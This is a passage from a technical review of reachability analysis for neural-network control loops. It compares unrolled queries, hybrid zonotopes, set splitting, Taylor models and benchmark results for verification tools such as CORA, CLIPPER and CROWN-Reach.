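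The drawback is wider ranges and therefore looser relaxations, like the one that gave [−8/3, 0] instead of [−2, 0] for the velocity of the object on the line. CLIPPER avoids even more visits by using interval arithmetic inside the controller, but it repeats the final pass for each of its 50 gradient steps.

Memory can run out before time does. If every layer has 100 neurons, a backward pass to bound one layer needs two 100 × 100 coefficient matrices at each earlier layer, which take about 80 kilobytes. A plain pass can discard them after using them, but an optimizer that improves the slopes of all passes together has to keep them, so 3,240 visits take about 260 megabytes. Graphics processors are fast because they bound many cases at once, and 1,000 cases would take 260 gigabytes. If the method uses preliminary sets and has four state variables to bound, 840 visits for 1,000 cases take less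 than 3 gigabytes.

Akinwande and colleagues ran their benchmark problems on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Rober and How's fully unrolled CROWN queries used up 32 gigabytes after 40 steps on the ground robot.

### Exact sets grow with every unstable neuron

Another option is to carry the exact reachable set forward and postpone the search over switches. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for loops in which recurrent ReLU networks represent both the plant and the controller. It describes each set as a hybrid zonotope, the set of points given by a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Some weights can take any value between −1 and 1, others only −1 or 1, and linear equations constrain the weights.

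Every unstable ReLU since the first step adds four continuous weights, one binary weight and three equations. If 20 steps have five unstable neurons each, the last set needs 400 continuous weights, 100 binary weights and 300 equations in addition to those for the initial set. The description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, but in this example it can represent up to 2^100 separate pieces.

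Zhang and Xu's example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, and its networks have 4 and 8 units. The total number of unstable ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the last set can have up to 512 pieces.

Zhang and Xu describe their method as working without unrolling, and it computes the sets one step at a time. But each set's description keeps the equations of all earlier neurons, so it contains the same information as a MILP over all the steps. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe set also requires solving a MILP, with the same exponential worst case.

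To limit this computation, Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of two-valued weights. They rank the unstable neurons of all layers and steps by the area of their triangle relaxation, which is −l·u/2 for an input range [l, u]. The neurons with the largest areas keep their exact description, and the rest use the triangle relaxation. For example, a neuron with range [−2, 1] has an area of 1 and ranks above one with range [−0.1, 2], whose area is 0.1. This ranking does not account for how strongly each neuron affects the later state.

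The paper proves that raising the cap never makes the sets larger. In the cart example, a cap of two gave sets visibly larger than the exact ones, but the paper reports no running times, so it is unclear how much time the cap saves.

### Spending the time on smaller starting sets

Suppose a plant rotates the state, a point in the plane, by 9 degrees around the origin at every step, and the initial set is an upright unit square centred on the origin. After one step, the smallest upright box containing the rotated square has side cos 9° + sin 9°, or about 1.14. A one-step method starts the next step from this box, so the box grows by the same factor at each step. After ten steps, the state has made a quarter turn and the true set is the original square again, but the box is 3.8 times as wide.

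An unrolled query multiplies the ten rotations together before computing a box, so its result is exact. Splitting the square into 100 cells takes 100 times as long as the plain one-step run. Each cell's box still becomes 3.8 times as wide, but the cells start only 0.1 wide, and together their boxes span a width of 1.28.

If every box widens by a factor of 1.14 per step, each further step requires cells about 1.14 times narrower to keep the excess the same. That means 1.3 times as many cells with two state variables and 2.2 times as many with six. The computation needed for splitting can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, as it can for a MILP. But if the loop contracts strongly enough to offset the widening, extra steps require no extra cells.

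Unlike unrolling, splitting also reduces relaxation error, and a computer can process the cells in parallel.

Splitting is common in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the July 2026 results of four tools run on the same server. The table lists some of the problems for which the tools split the initial set evenly.

| Problem | Tool | Starting boxes | Time |
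|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 240 | 66 s |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 s |
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which vary in the initial set. CROWN-Reach split three of those six into eight parts each and one into two, and left the other two whole. Splitting all six into eight parts would have produced 262,144 boxes. The choice of variables to split therefore matters as much as the number of boxes, and tools often leave that choice to the user.

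A different set representation can save more time than splitting. On the quadrotor, CORA, a tool that represents sets in more detail than boxes do, proved the same property in 33 seconds. A different controller can also help. In the navigation problem, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

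### Sets that carry dependencies forward

A zonotope is a hybrid zonotope with only continuous weights and no equations. A square is a zonotope with two vectors. We can rotate it by rotating its centre and both vectors, so ten steps give the exact square without adding cells or copies of earlier steps.

ReLUs complicate this. For x between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) equals x/2 + 1/4 plus an error between −1/4 and 1/4. A zonotope can store the error as another vector with its own weight, so that it can cancel later. Suppose x1 = max(x0, 0), and the next step computes x2 = 2·x1 − x1. Treating the errors in 2·x1 and x1 as unrelated intervals gives a bound of [−1, 3/2] on x2, while using the same error vector for both terms gives [−1/2, 1]. Backward propagation finds the true range, [0, 1].

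Each unstable neuron adds a vector to the zonotope, so the number of vectors grows with the horizon unless the tool merges small ones into a box, which again loses some of the dependencies. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the weights and so can represent curved sets.

The Taylor models that DiffReach uses are another way to carry dependencies forward. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tools that pass on a set of possible states from those that pass on a function of the initial state, as Taylor models do. Keeping this link to the initial state lets Taylor models handle larger initial sets and longer horizons, but their polynomial arithmetic takes more computation. A cubic polynomial in four variables has up to 35 terms, and one in twelve variables has up to 455.

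Higher-degree polynomials can follow a ReLU more closely. Over [−1, 1], a ReLU lies between (x + 1)²/4 − 1/4 and (x + 1)²/4, a band half as wide as the linear one around x/2 + 1/4. POLAR-Express builds such bands from Bernstein polynomials, which never fall below a convex function they approximate. It shifts the polynomial down by half its largest error, so that it errs equally far above and below the ReLU. In one example, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for its predecessor, and gave tighter sets.

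Nesting quadratics produces polynomials of ever higher degree, so a tool has to cut the polynomial off at some degree and move the higher-degree terms into the error interval. Wang and colleagues keep that interval in symbolic form as it passes through the network's layers, so that its parts can cancel as they do in a zonotope.

The computation per step of these methods stays roughly constant if the tool limits the size of its sets, so total computation grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. But a forward method has to approximate each neuron once and use that approximation for all later quantities, whereas a backward query can choose new lines to approximate the neuron for each quantity.

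Polytopes with more faces than a box also preserve some dependencies, but Chen and colleagues considered choosing good directions for the faces an open challenge. Entesari and Fazlyab choose them automatically at each step, using the singular value decomposition of the loop's linear layers and the shape of its activation functions. But a polytope is an inconvenient starting point for the next step. Bounding a function over it takes a linear program, while a box needs only a short formula, and a polytope is hard to cut into cells. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore compute each polytope directly from the initial box, with an unrolled query.

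### Twelve benchmark problems

Akinwande and colleagues compared tools from several of these families on 12 problems from nine of the 2025 competition's systems, converting the plants to discrete time with Euler steps. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool did not support the problem or returned no conclusive result. An asterisk marks properties that do not hold in the discrete-time version, where the time given is for computing the sets.

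| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle (car) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
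| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved ten problems, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and OvertPoly four each. These totals include the four problems with false properties, which no tool could prove. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five, and CLIPPER's extra proof was for attitude control.

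CORA had the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's lead to CLIPPER's boxes, which widen when the reachable set rotates, such as when the car or robot turns. On the car, CORA took 13 seconds without unrolling, while CLIPPER took 79 because it needed more splitting to make up for the boxes. On the first navigation problem, CLIPPER ended with the smaller set but took more than three times as long.

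These results do not show how much unrolling helped, because it is unclear which of CLIPPER's proofs needed an unrolled query. The tools also differ in how they relax the plant and controller and in which hardware they use well. OvertPoly's low total has more to do with its MILP, which, like OVERT's, requires a ReLU controller. The airplane has a ReLU controller, but its MILP was too large.

Settings also affected the comparison. Akinwande and colleagues first ran CORA with the same default settings on every problem. Switching to CORA's competition settings made its sets smaller but didn't change its verdicts. For cruise control, CORA crashed with the competition script's limit on the number of vectors in its zonotopes, so they set a lower limit. CROWN-Reach had no discrete-time mode, so they changed its source code.

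A test of unrolling would have to compare runs with and without the unrolled queries, using the same tool, relaxations, cells and time limit. OVERT's runs with and without restarts come closest, but the unrolled version had more time.

### The same systems in continuous time

CLIPPER did not take part in the 2026 competition, where CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach analysed the systems in continuous time. Three of the four properties that fail in the Euler version, those of TORA 2, TORA 3 and the pendulum, hold in continuous time, and several tools proved them. The Euler version's time step is therefore long enough to change whether a property holds.

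The tools also rank differently in continuous time. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA proved the attitude control property in 5.2 seconds, although it had failed on the Euler version. It also proved the quadrotor property, which no tool had done in discrete time. None of the four tools solved the docking problem, whose safety limit is a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's position and velocity.

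JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. On the same hardware, its time for TORA's ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Software changes alone can therefore make a tool about three times faster, so a threefold difference between two tools is weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

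The competition's controllers are all small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, but long horizons can make even these hard to verify. In the CartPole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers up to 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency is why most tools failed. CORA succeeded only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of the four state variables, or 2.6% of its volume. Unrolling all 500 steps and recomputing every neuron's range would take about 500 times as many layer visits as a one-step run.
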